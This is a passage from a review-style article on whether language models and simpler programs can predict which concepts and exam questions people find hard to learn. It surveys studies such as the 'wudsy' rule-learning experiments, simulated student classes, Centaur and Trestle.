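Here $X_1, \dots, X_K$ are the example numbers, and $p(C)$, the prior, is how plausible the concept was before any examples. The product favours concepts that contain few other numbers. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two from 2 to 64. If each example is a random member of the concept, the four numbers above are $(50/6)^4 \approx 4{,}800$ times as likely under "powers of two" as under "even numbers".

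This system matched people's ratings decently when its prior came from an ordinary language model, and very closely when the prior was fitted to human ratings. GPT-4's own judgements were quite different from people's, though not necessarily wrong, since there is no correct answer to whether 30 belongs with 60. The human data came from only eight people, so the close match is to the average of a small group.

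### Does training on human answers carry over to new rules?

A model is no use for forecasting human results if it must first see them for every rule. Loo and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Gemma 7B on human answers for 92 rules and tested it on the other 20. It matched people on those 20 about as well as a copy trained on all 112.

The new rules shared parts with the old ones, though. Training on "circle or blue, but not both" covers most of what a model needs for "circle or not blue, but not both". For a harder test, the researchers used two rules from Ellis's work that depend on which colour is in the majority or the minority in a set, which none of the 112 rules does. The model performed almost exactly as it had before fine-tuning. Even after further training on the minority rule, its $R^2$ on the majority rule rose only from 0 to 0.22.

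These results suggest that researchers could run a proxy study more cheaply by teaching people a sample of the concepts, fine-tuning a model on their answers, and using the model to predict their answers on the rest. This should work best when the concepts are combinations of familiar parts. Concepts from inside an AI system may not be built this way, in which case fine-tuning might not improve the model's predictions.

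### Rules that people learned and models didn't

Even the copy of Gemma trained on human answers to all 112 rules failed on some rules that people could learn. On "same color as another object", it stayed near chance while people reached high accuracy. A researcher who used this model to screen concepts would have wrongly discarded that rule.

GPT-4 had trouble with the same rule. In a separate experiment, Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state the rule it was using before labelling each set. Its final answer for "same color as another object" was a long list that included large circles and medium triangles, and it fitted only 39% of the labels GPT-4 had seen. Its stated rule for "one of the smallest", which people picked up quickly, fitted 35%.

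At the end of a list, GPT-4 never stated a correct first-order rule, but it stated a rule equivalent to the correct one for 44.1% of the propositional rules. It tended to string together descriptions of the objects that had been labeled "wudsy" so far. Its labels agreed with its stated rules over 95% of the time, so those rules do seem to describe how it labeled the objects. GPT-4 was less accurate when it had to state a rule, scoring 68.7% on first-order rules compared with 73.7% when it didn't, so some of these failures might disappear if it only had to label the objects.

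It's hard to say whether people would state the rules any better. Piantadosi and colleagues asked them to, but the answers were too ambiguous to analyse. People learning "the unique tallest" and people learning "one of the tallest", which allows ties, both wrote "tallest".

### Agreement on answers is not agreement on difficulty

The $R^2$ that Loo and colleagues report doesn't directly show whether the rules that are hardest for a model are also hardest for people, because it compares answers to single objects. In an invented example, half of the objects under each of two rules are wudsy:

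| Learner and rule | "Yes" to wudsy objects | "Yes" to other objects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, rule A | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| People, rule B | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Model, rule A | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Model, rule B | 90% | 10% | 90% |

The $R^2$ over these objects is 0.92, higher than the best result for Gemma. But rule B is harder for people, while rule A is harder for the model.

A model and a group of people can also find the same rules harder despite a lower $R^2$. For example, both could get 75% of the objects right under one rule and 95% under another, but make their mistakes on different objects. GPT-4's modest $R^2$ of 0.484 therefore doesn't rule out good rank agreement.

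The reversal in the table was possible because the two rules were close in difficulty. The real rules range from ones that almost everyone learned to ones that perhaps nobody did, so a model whose $R^2$ is 84.8% probably puts them in roughly the same order as people do. It is much less clear whether models without fine-tuning do too.

Loo and colleagues don't report a correlation between how hard the 112 rules are for models and how hard they are for people. They plot how far GPT-4 and Gemma 7B scored above or below the median person on each rule, but these differences don't show whether models and people find the same rules hard. Their data and those of Piantadosi and colleagues are public, so anyone could calculate the correlation from the average accuracy of each model and of people on each rule, without running a new experiment.

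Raw accuracy would give too rosy a result, because some rules are easier to guess. If a fraction $p$ of the objects are wudsy, a learner who says "yes" at the same rate but otherwise guesses at random will be right with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

The guessing rate is 50% when half of the objects are wudsy and about 90% when only one in twenty is. A model and a person who had both learned nothing would therefore appear to agree that the rule with fewer wudsy objects was easier. Subtracting the guessing rate from each score would remove most of this effect. It wouldn't correct the scores of people or models who learn a similar but wrong rule, such as "one of the largest" instead of "the only largest", and still get most of the labels right.

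The correlation of 0.9 between the two human lists is a rough standard for judging a model. A model whose scores correlated that strongly with people's would predict difficulty about as well as another group of people who had seen different examples. Both correlations should use the same correction for guessing.

### Other evidence on simplicity and categories

In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) tested whether Feldman's link between length and difficulty holds for language models. They invented the word "bnik" and gave models 20 labelled examples, such as one in which there are 15 apples, Alice has 10 of them, and Alice has bnik of the apples. They measured each meaning's complexity by counting the operators in its shortest formula. "Less than 5" has one operator, and "between 5 and 10" has three because it joins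 two comparisons with "and".

All four models did worse as complexity rose. Accuracy fell from 90% to 74% for Qwen2-72B and from 83% to 66% for Gemma 2 9B between the simplest and the most complex of five classes of concepts. The correlations between complexity and accuracy were between −0.85 and −0.96, but each was calculated from just five class averages. Those averages don't show any differences among the 18 concepts in a class, so a researcher couldn't use the correlations to choose between two concepts of similar length.

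Wang and colleagues found that the language models they tested, like people, learn shorter rules more easily. This is some reason to expect the order of difficulty to be similar for models and people, but they didn't test any people. They also warn that newer models might not behave this way.

Jagadish and colleagues compared an AI system with people on Shepard's six types, but the system wasn't a language model. They asked Claude 2 to invent about 10,000 realistic category problems, such as telling healthy foods from unhealthy ones by their sodium, fat and protein. They then trained a smaller neural network to solve problems like these from examples. The six types had the same order of difficulty for this network as for people. A similar network trained on artificial problems matched people's error rates much less closely, with a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 0.03 for the first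 network.

The researchers adjusted how random the network's choices were to match people's errors as closely as possible. This setting mostly affects how many errors the network makes, so it probably doesn't explain why the order matches. But six types are very few to rank. Jagadish and colleagues also tried language models directly as stand-ins for people, and these predicted human choices less well than the network did. A language model may therefore be more useful for generating a proxy learner's practice problems than as the proxy learner itself.

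More recent work studies how models learn categories but doesn't examine which ones people find hard. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, gave small models four members of a category, such as four birds, and measured how much more likely other members became as the next word. They could predict a good part of the change inside the model by averaging its representations of the four words and applying one fixed transformation. The transformation strengthens features that are generally useful for finding what words have in common, and it also worked on categories not used to fit it.

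If models rely on a general sense of which features matter, they should quickly learn concepts that depend on features that mattered in their training text. Models and people would then agree on what is hard only if people's experience favoured the same features. Lepori and colleagues used mostly familiar categories, from birds to prime numbers, and caution that their results may not extend to concepts made up on the spot. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) studies how the wording of training text affects what models learn about categories, again without human learners.

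### Have newer models become better stand-ins?

The main results on the wudsy task come from models released in 2023 and early 2024, and Loo and colleagues left newer ones to future work. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a student thesis from Brown University, tested Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.3 70B and models from the Gemma 2 family on the task. The two large Llama models did better than GPT-4 when they had to label objects and state the rule, though the GPT-4 results come from Loo and colleagues, who scored stated rules slightly differently. But without training on human answers, no model's answers correlated highly with people's, so being better at the task doesn't seem to have made these models much better at predicting people.

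The thesis also reports preliminary tests on a small Llama model, in which the researchers switched the label that the model had just given to an object, for example from "True" to "False", before asking for its rule. The stated rule changed about 90% of the time. At least with a small model, asking for the rule may therefore produce a justification of the last answer and a poor record of what the model learned from the examples.

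The same model can give different results a year later. When Loo and colleagues retested GPT-4 in March 2025, using the same version name as in April 2024, its accuracy on first-order rules had fallen from 73.7% to 69.3%. They think OpenAI had probably changed the model. Their new prompt may also have lowered accuracy, because it asked GPT-4 to describe its rule before labelling the objects, and accuracy had also been lower in their earlier experiment with stated rules. Either way, a forecast based on a commercial model may be hard to reproduce.

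Researchers also disagree about what a good match would mean. Jake Russin, a postdoctoral researcher who works with Pavlick, notes in The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026) that training on human language implicitly rewards models for mimicking human thinking. A close match may therefore be only imitation. Imitation could be good enough for forecasting how people will do on ordinary rules, but it's less reliable for concepts that nobody has written about, because the model has no human behaviour to copy.

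None of these studies ran the wudsy task on a model from 2025 or 2026. Stronger models would probably get nearly every rule right by the end, so their final scores would be an even worse measure of difficulty than GPT-4's are on propositional rules. A new comparison would have to record how many sets a model needs for each rule before it stops making mistakes, and check whether the rules that take the model more sets also take people more.

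## Can language models predict what students find difficult?

Language models can predict which exam questions students get wrong, but their accuracy depends heavily on how researchers use them. Asking a model to rate a question's difficulty usually produces poor predictions. When a model instead simulates a class of students answering the questions, its scores have correlated with real students' scores at up to 0.82 on one set of maths questions, but at only 0.31 on another.

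These figures concern difficulty at a single moment. A question can be hard for students only because nobody has taught them the topic yet, and a short lesson might make it easy. Predicting exam results is therefore easier than predicting learnability, which is measured by comparing scores before and after teaching.

### How test designers measure difficulty

Test designers call each question an item, and the simplest measure of its difficulty is the share of students who get it wrong. The trouble is that the same item looks easier when stronger students take the test. Item response theory deals with this by estimating an ability for each student and a difficulty for each item. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, a student with ability $\theta$ answers an item of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

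$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

A student whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting the item right. If the student's ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%.

Exam boards usually find out how difficult a new question is by trying it on students, which can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. They have done this for decades, so researchers can check a proxy learner against reliable human results for thousands of questions, far more than the hundred or so rules in the "wudsy" experiments.

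### Ratings and models' own mistakes

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 language models with students on four exams. It used 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each answered by more than 300 medical students, and 793 English reading questions from Cambridge. The 1,338 reading and writing questions and 1,385 maths questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, were labelled only "easy", "medium" or "hard".

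The researchers used the models to estimate question difficulty in two ways. First, they showed each model a question with its correct answer and asked how difficult it was. Second, they had the models take the exams without seeing the answers, and fitted a Rasch model to the results, treating the 21 models as students. The table gives Spearman correlations with human difficulty, which are 1 if the two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

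| Source of the difficulty score | Medicine | English reading | SAT reading and writing | SAT maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, average of 21 models | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Ratings by GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Ratings by GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Mistakes of all 21 models | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

The coarse SAT labels don't explain the low correlations. If the three labels were equally common, a model that ranked every question correctly by difficulty could still reach a correlation of about 0.94.

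Li and colleagues conclude that models' mistakes are an even worse guide to what students find difficult than the models' difficulty ratings. This is true for a good rater such as GPT-4.1, but a typical model's ratings did no better than the mistakes. Both averaged 0.28 over the four exams.

The language models' mistakes provide little information, mainly because the models make so few. For 76% of the medical questions, over 90% of the models answered correctly. The same was true for 70% of the third that students found hardest. In a Rasch model, a question's estimated difficulty depends only on how many test-takers solved it, so 21 language models can produce at most 22 different difficulty estimates. Three quarters of the medical questions have one of the three lowest estimates.

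Stronger models weren't reliably better at rating difficulty. GPT-5 was the best of all on medicine, but it averaged 0.34 over the four exams, behind GPT-4.1 at 0.44 and the older GPT-4o at 0.40. The weakest models were still by far the worst, with Llama 2 7B at 0.04. Models seem to need some competence to judge difficulty, but beyond a certain point more competence doesn't help much.

Combining several models doesn't help much either, because the advanced models' difficulty ratings are closer to each other than to how difficult students find the questions. On SAT maths, averaging the ratings of the best 14 models raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, but adding weaker models lowered it. On medicine, adding weaker models lowered the correlation straight away.

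A model's difficulty ratings also have little to do with its own mistakes. On average, models rated a question they got wrong as harder than one they got right only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 did so 67% of the time. This is another reason to teach an agent a concept and measure the result instead of asking it whether the concept is hard.

### Why telling a model to be a weak student often fails

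To get models that know too much to imitate people who know less, Li and colleagues asked them to act as weak, average or strong students. Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. On SAT maths, GPT-5 scored 92.4% with no assigned role and 91.4% as a weak student, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 72.7% to 75.0% when it acted as a weak student.

Asking a model to rate difficulty from the point of view of one kind of student also sometimes improved the match with people and sometimes worsened it. But averaging a model's ratings over all the prompts, including the one with no role, raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues think averaging helped by cancelling out noise, not because the models had successfully imitated students. That seems likely, and averaging the same number of ratings from a single prompt would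 help test it.

Role-play can greatly change a model's scores without making them more like human scores. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested 11 models on 489 questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests representative samples of US pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. They placed the models on the same ability scale as the pupils, so a model at the 50th percentile did as well as the average pupil.

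Most models scored far above average when they weren't asked to play a student. Qwen2.5-7B fell from the 98th percentile in reading to the 5th when asked to be an average fourth-grader. OpenAI's o3-mini stayed above the 95th percentile in maths at every grade, with or without such instructions. On average, the instructions brought the 11 models closer to the 50th percentile in every subject and grade, but in maths they were still 27 to 30 percentiles away. No combination of model and prompt worked for all grades and both subjects, and models specially trained for teaching were no better than the rest.

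Even a model at the 50th percentile might be a bad proxy for pupils. Srivatsa and colleagues calculated each question's difficulty as $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, where $p$ is the share of pupils who solved it, and then estimated each model's ability. Once the difficulties are fixed, a Rasch ability estimate depends only on how many questions a test-taker gets right. A model that solved the hardest half of the questions would get the same percentile as one that solved the easiest half. The study therefore tests whether models score as highly as pupils, but provides little evidence of whether they find the same questions hard.

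### Simulated classes

Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, got much better results from role-play, using 631 NAEP maths questions. They told a model that it was, for example, an eighth-grade student at the "Basic" level, described what such students can do, and had it answer a question. They collected 300 answers to each question, from 75 imaginary students below Basic, 105 at Basic, 75 at Proficient and 45 at Advanced. They then compared the share of these answers that were correct with the share of real pupils who had got the question right.

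| Model | Accuracy as itself | Correlation, grade 4 | Correlation, grade 8 | Correlation, grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The headline correlations of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three grades come from combining the three best models, all from the Gemma family. They are slightly inflated because the researchers used the same questions to pick the best models and to calculate the correlations. But combining all ten models tested still gave 0.73, 0.72 and 0.74.

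Acquaye and colleagues highlight that models with weaker maths tend to simulate classes better, presumably because a model that struggles with a question can give a more realistic range of answers. The Gemma models fit this explanation, but Llama 3.1 8B doesn't. It is worse at maths than either Qwen model in the table and much worse at predicting what pupils find difficult. A researcher who chose a model only because it was weak at maths could easily end up with a poor proxy for pupils.

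### Why the simulated classes did so much better

One important difference between the two studies is the number of answers per question. When Li and colleagues had models take the exams, each model's answer to a question was either right or wrong. If a model would solve one question 95% of the time and another 60%, a single attempt at each will often make them look equally easy, while 300 attempts will reveal the difference. Acquaye and colleagues found that larger classes helped, though a class of 50 using Gemma 2 9B already reached correlations of 0.57 to 0.67.

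The instructions differed too. Acquaye and colleagues described each skill level in detail, while Li and colleagues deliberately said little about what a weak student is like, to see how the models would interpret the idea. The questions also covered very different subjects, including school maths and medicine.

It isn't clear how much the role-play itself contributed. Finding out would require sampling 300 answers from the same model with no student to imitate. The effect of students' names is a reason for caution about how realistic the classes are. When Acquaye and colleagues gave all 50 students in a class the same first name, the correlation for grade 12 was 0.77 if they were all called Inaaya and 0.48 if they were all called Eun. The correlation was 0.74 for a class with varied names and 0.67 for one with no names. The researchers don't know whether this difference is due to stereotypes,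 more specific prompts or something else.

Ratings also did worse here than in the study by Li and colleagues. Correlations between pupils' results and the models' predicted percentages ranged from −0.14 to 0.14, and GPT-4o's ranged from 0.01 to 0.15. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's ratings reached 0.55 on SAT maths. Li and colleagues gave the models the correct answer and asked about difficulty, whereas Acquaye and colleagues asked what percentage of pupils in a grade would succeed. Either the wording of the prompt or the choice of questions evidently matters a lot, so a single test can't show how good a model's ratings are in general.

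The same is true of simulated classes. Acquaye and colleagues repeated their method on 150 questions for UK middle-school pupils from Eedi, a maths learning platform. The correlation was just 0.31, slightly above the 0.28 of a model trained on real students' results. NAEP questions are public and may have been in the models' training data, which could partly explain the difference. Acquaye and colleagues reply that pupils' success rates are stored separately from the questions, and that a model that had memorised the rates should have done well when asked for them directly. This is a good argument that the models hadn't memorised the rates, but familiarity with the questions could still affect which ones a model solves.

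The simulated students also tended to make different mistakes from real pupils. Their most common wrong answer matched the pupils' on only 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. Picking at random among the three wrong options on a four-option question would match a third of the time, not the 25% that Acquaye and colleagues give as chance, so the worst models did no better than chance. This may not matter to a researcher who only wants to rank questions, but it matters more to anyone designing an explanation, who needs to know what the learner has misunderstood.

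### Simulated students who study

None of the simulated classes learned anything. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes LearnerAgent, a system that puts simulated students through a year of English grammar. The students are copies of Qwen2.5-7B, taught by a larger model. In each of the first three weeks of a month, they study new material and take a test. They then choose whether to revise or rest before a monthly exam. Their weights never change. Instead, the system stores their notes, past answers and feedback in a memory and adds the relevant parts to the model's input.

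Three of the students have personalities. The "deep" learner wants to understand, the "surface" learner wants good marks, and the "lazy" learner wants to avoid effort. A fourth, the "general" learner, has none, to show how the model behaves by default. The monthly exams include trap questions, which look like familiar ones but have different answers. In one, a small change to the sentence makes the correct answer "breaking" instead of "broken".

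All four students' monthly scores rose over the year. The deep learner did best on the trap questions, while the surface learner did best on ordinary revision questions and badly on the traps. Yuan and colleagues had told the surface learner to rely on memorised answers and to "feel lost with new question types", and had told the deep learner to analyse a question's logic even if its format was new. The students were therefore largely following their descriptions, which limits what these results show about shallow learning.

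The general learner is more informative because nobody had told it how to learn. It studied diligently and grew more confident, yet did almost as badly on the trap questions as the surface learner. When the simulated students debated questions on which they disagreed, they rejected at least 87% of wrong arguments but accepted only 17% to 22% of correct ones, so they mostly kept their original answers. Yuan and colleagues drew on theories from educational psychology but did not directly compare the simulated students' progress with that of real pupils, so the rising scores don't show that LearnerAgent could forecast a real class's progress.

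Another approach is to remove knowledge from a model and then teach it again. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* did this with Mistral-7B and 2,074 multiple-choice questions about Python. To make the model forget a question, the researchers fine-tuned it towards plausible wrong answers. The original model's accuracy was about 85%. It fell to about 75% when they selected 10% of the questions to be forgotten, and to below 50% when they selected half.

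The researchers then retaught the model, either by fine-tuning it on the correct answers or through a conversation with an AI coach. In the conversation, the model answered a question and explained its answer, and the coach corrected it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on this conversation before it tried again. Both methods recovered part of the lost accuracy, but the recovery was less complete when the model had forgotten more.

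This comes much closer to measuring learnability, since the model starts without the knowledge and improves after a lesson. But a model with suppressed knowledge of Python may need only a short lesson to recover it, while a person who has never programmed must learn it from scratch. The model could therefore quickly relearn concepts that beginners learn slowly. Comparing the concepts the model relearns most slowly with those that beginners learn most slowly would show whether this is a problem.

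### Training on human choices

Centaur, the model fine-tuned on millions of choices from psychology experiments, learns human limits from human data. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) started from Llama 3.1 70B and added new weights equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained only the new weights, and only to predict what participants chose. Many of the experiments involve learning from feedback over a series of choices, so Centaur could in principle reproduce how people learn as well as how they perform by the end.

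For participants who weren't in its training data, Centaur assigned a probability of about 64% (geometric mean) to the choices they made. Unmodified Llama assigned about 56%, and models that psychologists had designed for the specific experiments assigned about 57%. Centaur also outperformed Llama on experiments that weren't in its training data, including one that put a familiar task in a new story and one on logical reasoning.

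These tests gave Centaur a person's previous choices and had it predict the next one. Critics suspect that it relies on those choices and largely ignores the task. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) formally sets out the strongest version of this suspicion, in which past choices contain all the available information about the next one, so a model could predict it just as well without the instructions, the feedback or the options. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on four experiments after removing its instructions or replacing them with misleading ones. They concluded that it had probably overfitted its training data, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*.

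A researcher forecasting how people will learn a new concept has no human choices to give the model, so the model must make its own choices from the start and continue from the feedback it gets. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain why a model that predicts people's next choices well may still fail at this. For example, a person might choose between two slot machines 100 times. The first pays out more often until halfway through, when the second becomes better, and the person switches after 55 choices. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right 98 times out of 99, but it will never switch when it plays by itself.

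Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on a task like this and found that it predicted choices better than Llama but adapted less well when it played by itself. In some runs it never switched. The result is somewhat weakened because the choices it predicted came from a simple learning program rather than people.

They also tested Centaur on a task with human data, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur didn't show this pattern. Binz and colleagues had run the same task and found that Centaur earned about as much as people, averaging 54.1 compared with 52.8. Centaur could have earned a similar amount while choosing differently, but Binz and colleagues also reported that it explored deliberately about as much as people did, which is harder to reconcile with the later result.

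The test closest to learning a concept was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which wasn't in Centaur's training data. People have to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and notice when the rule changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to the old rule and by abandoning the right one. A model designed for the task predicted people's choices better than Centaur did and behaved more like them.

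Cognitive scientists have also objected that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can, so training on human choices evidently doesn't guarantee human limits on memory. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, goes further and calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. That might be acceptable for forecasting. Namazova and colleagues themselves say that a simulator needn't explain behaviour if it reproduces it, as AlphaFold predicts the shape of proteins without modelling how they fold. Even *Toward an automated science of the mind*, a 2026 paper more favourable to such models, recommends that researchers keep checking them against human data the models haven't seen.

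Maia, a chess neural network that McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020, was trained to predict the moves people play online, whereas AlphaZero learned to find the best moves. Its nine versions cover player ratings from 1100 to 1900, and each is most accurate for players near its level. Maia would be a more human-like student than an early copy of AlphaZero, though its strongest version is far below the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study. But each version only describes how players at one level choose moves. Comparing the 1100 and 1900 versions shows what stronger players do differently, but not what a weaker player would learn from a given set of puzzles.

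### Programs that start with little knowledge

All of these language models begin with too much knowledge, which researchers then try to hide or remove. Researchers can instead build a learner that starts with almost none. In *Model Human Learners*, MacLellan (2025) used Trestle, a program that isn't a language model. At first it can only add, subtract, multiply and divide. When it can't produce a next step, it requests a demonstration and searches for operations that would explain it. If a tutor writes 6 as a denominator, for example, Trestle might find that multiplying the original denominators gives 6. It turns this into a general skill, tries the skill on later problems and adjusts it when the tutor marks an answer right or wrong.

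MacLellan compared Trestle with people in two existing experiments. In the first, 79 students practised adding and multiplying fractions, either one type of problem at a time or with all types mixed together. In the second, 202 people had to discover the rule behind a set of arithmetic puzzles. Some people got puzzles where only the correct procedure gave a whole number, while the rest got puzzles where wrong procedures could give whole numbers too. MacLellan ran a copy of Trestle for each participant. In the fractions experiment, each copy got the same problems in the same order as its human counterpart.

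| Result | People | Trestle |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions: odds of success in practice, mixed relative to separate | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Fractions: odds of success on the later test, mixed relative to separate | 2.35 | 7.75 |
| Puzzles: accuracy when only the correct procedure gave a whole number | 19.1% | 19.6% |
| Puzzles: accuracy when wrong procedures could too | 8.8% | 10.0% |

The table covers only the hard puzzles, for which earlier knowledge was little help. Mixed practice made students perform worse during the lesson but better afterwards, and it had the same effect on Trestle. This is stronger evidence than a match on final scores, because someone who looked only at performance during practice would have recommended the wrong lesson. Trestle's absolute scores on fractions were much less close to students' scores. It got every first problem wrong, while students got only about 54% wrong,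 because many already knew something about fractions.

The puzzle experiment shows that a simple learner can also help test explanations of human performance. The psychologists who ran it had suggested that people did better in the first condition because whole numbers are easier to work with. Trestle handles fractions as easily as whole numbers, yet it did better in that condition too. MacLellan attributes the difference to the other puzzles allowing more false leads. In one of them, the answer 4 should come from 7 − 3 but could also come from 2 + 2 or 2 × 2, so a learner can get full marks while picking up the wrong rule.

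MacLellan never fitted Trestle to the human results, but they were already available when the simulations ran. There were also only two experiments, and if each had only one effect to predict, random guessing would get both directions right a quarter of the time. The reversal in the first experiment and the close scores in the second make luck less plausible, but both experiments involve arithmetic, and Trestle has the right operations for that built in.

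In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (2014), Patil, Zhu, Kopeć and Love used a model that sorts a new item by comparing it with examples it remembers. One version had limited, unreliable access to those examples, as people seem to, and the other had no such limit. The researchers calculated the best training examples for each version and then taught people with them. People did best on new items after learning with the examples chosen for the limited version. Those examples were idealised, with fewer ambiguous cases near the boundary between categories.

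In that experiment, giving the proxy learner a human weakness led directly to better lessons for people. But the researchers had to know in advance which weakness mattered. Neither their model nor Trestle could read an explanation of an unfamiliar concept, so researchers still need a language model for that, and a way to tell where its limits differ from a person's.

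## Why can a concept be easy for an agent and hard for a person?

An agent usually learns under better conditions than a person. It may already know the concept, and it can reread every example and check many more guesses about what the examples have in common. These advantages make concepts look easier for people than they are. Other differences, such as how the order of examples affects learning, can bias a forecast of human learning in either direction.

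### Recognising a concept instead of learning it

Linguistics olympiads give contestants a few phrases in an unfamiliar language, with translations, and ask them to work out the language's rules. A language model that already knows the language can answer without working them out. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) respelled the languages in 82 problems from the UK competition, which made the words unrecognisable but kept the rules intact. The best models' scores fell from about 0.59 to 0.48. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still got 8% of the original answers right, but only 2% of the respelled ones.

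Lost knowledge doesn't explain all of that fall, because strange spelling can also make a puzzle harder. In a trial with 172 people, performance was 5.7% lower on respelled versions of six fairly easy problems.

Prior knowledge can also distort a measure of learnability that includes a test before the lesson. Suppose a researcher teaches an agent the concept "prime number" under the invented name "dax". The agent starts at chance because the name is new to it. After a few examples it works out that "dax" means prime, and it then gets everything right. The gain is large and the concept passes a teachability filter, but the agent has only learned a new name for a familiar concept. Someone who has never heard of primes would need a much longer lesson.

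Models can sometimes recognise a disguised concept. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had models play a game in which two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. The game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers fit into a grid where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. Three small models named tic-tac-toe in 92% to 95% of their reasoning summaries. When the researchers added 5 to every number, the share fell to between 26% and 54%. One of the three, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, still chose an optimal move 99% of the time, so it evidently didn't need to name the game to play it well. The other two played worse than they did at ordinary tic-tac-toe.

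Another check is to remove evidence, as *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) does by deleting single examples from linguistics puzzles and recording which questions depend on them. If an agent still answers a question after losing the example it depends on, it either knew the answer already or guessed.

### Memory

An agent's examples all stay in its input, so it can consult the first as easily as the last. People have to remember their examples, which changes how they search. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on a game where they had to discover potion recipes. People often tried ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen: the first with the second, then the first with the third, and so on. Someone who does this only has to remember the last combination, not every failure.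 People did this about 13 times on average, while no model averaged more than four.

The researchers then limited how much of the game's history the models could see, in the most extreme case to 12 of its 188 rounds. Most models did worse, but none searched more like a person. A memory limit can therefore bring an agent's score closer to people's without making it learn the way they do.

Forgetting over days is harder to imitate. In one of the experiments that MacLellan simulated, mixed practice helped fractions students on a later test. *Interleaved Multitask Learning with Energy Modulated Learning Progress* (2025) describes experiments by Rohrer and colleagues in which mixed practice still had an advantage after 30 days. An agent tested with its examples still in view can't forget them, so its performance can't predict how well people will remember the lesson.

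Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) reports that both people and neural networks are more likely to retain tasks they found hard to get right. The neuroscientist Michael Frank explains that errors prompt the brain to update long-term memory. If so, people may soon forget a lesson that lets an agent succeed immediately, and choosing lessons by how quickly an agent succeeds might favour the wrong ones.

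### Computation

How hard a puzzle is for a model can depend on how long the model reasons. Khouja and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.13 on the respelled linguistics puzzles at its low reasoning setting and 0.31 at its high one.

Chess shows how far this advantage can go. An engine rates a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and the rating assumes that both sides will play the best moves. It is of little use to a player who can't find those moves. In *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, Barthelemy (2025) estimated how often this happens. If the best move is $\Delta$ centipawns better than the second best, a player finds it with probability

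$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\Delta_0}},$$

where $\Delta_0$ is roughly the smallest difference the player can notice. Barthelemy set it at 100 for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts. The difficulty of a line of $n$ half-moves (one half-move is a move by one side) is its entropy, measured in bits:

$$S = -\log_2 \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i.$$

The player has to find the opponent's best moves too. In an invented line of eight half-moves, where the best move is always 50 centipawns better than the next, the formulas give:

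| Player | Chance of finding each move | Chance of finding the whole line | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 62% | 2% | 5.5 |
| Intermediate | 73% | 8% | 3.6 |
| Expert | 99% | 95% | 0.1 |

Barthelemy assumed that people can manage roughly four bits of entropy and analysed about 9,500 chess positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship. Average entropy stayed between six and seven bits for beginners, while for experts it began at around four and soon fell. Experts had trouble mainly when neither side was ahead by more than a pawn, as in about 64% of positions.

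No players took part, so these are predictions about people, not measurements. The differences between beginners and experts largely follow from the values chosen for $\Delta_0$. Four bits is also a strange limit, because by the same formula it means a 1 in 16 chance of finding the whole line. Still, the calculation suggests that an agent with a search program could easily learn a concept that most people couldn't use because it helps only after a long run of precise moves. An example may be the queen sacrifice that Schut and colleagues showed to a grandmaster, which came several moves after a quiet bishop move.

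### Input format

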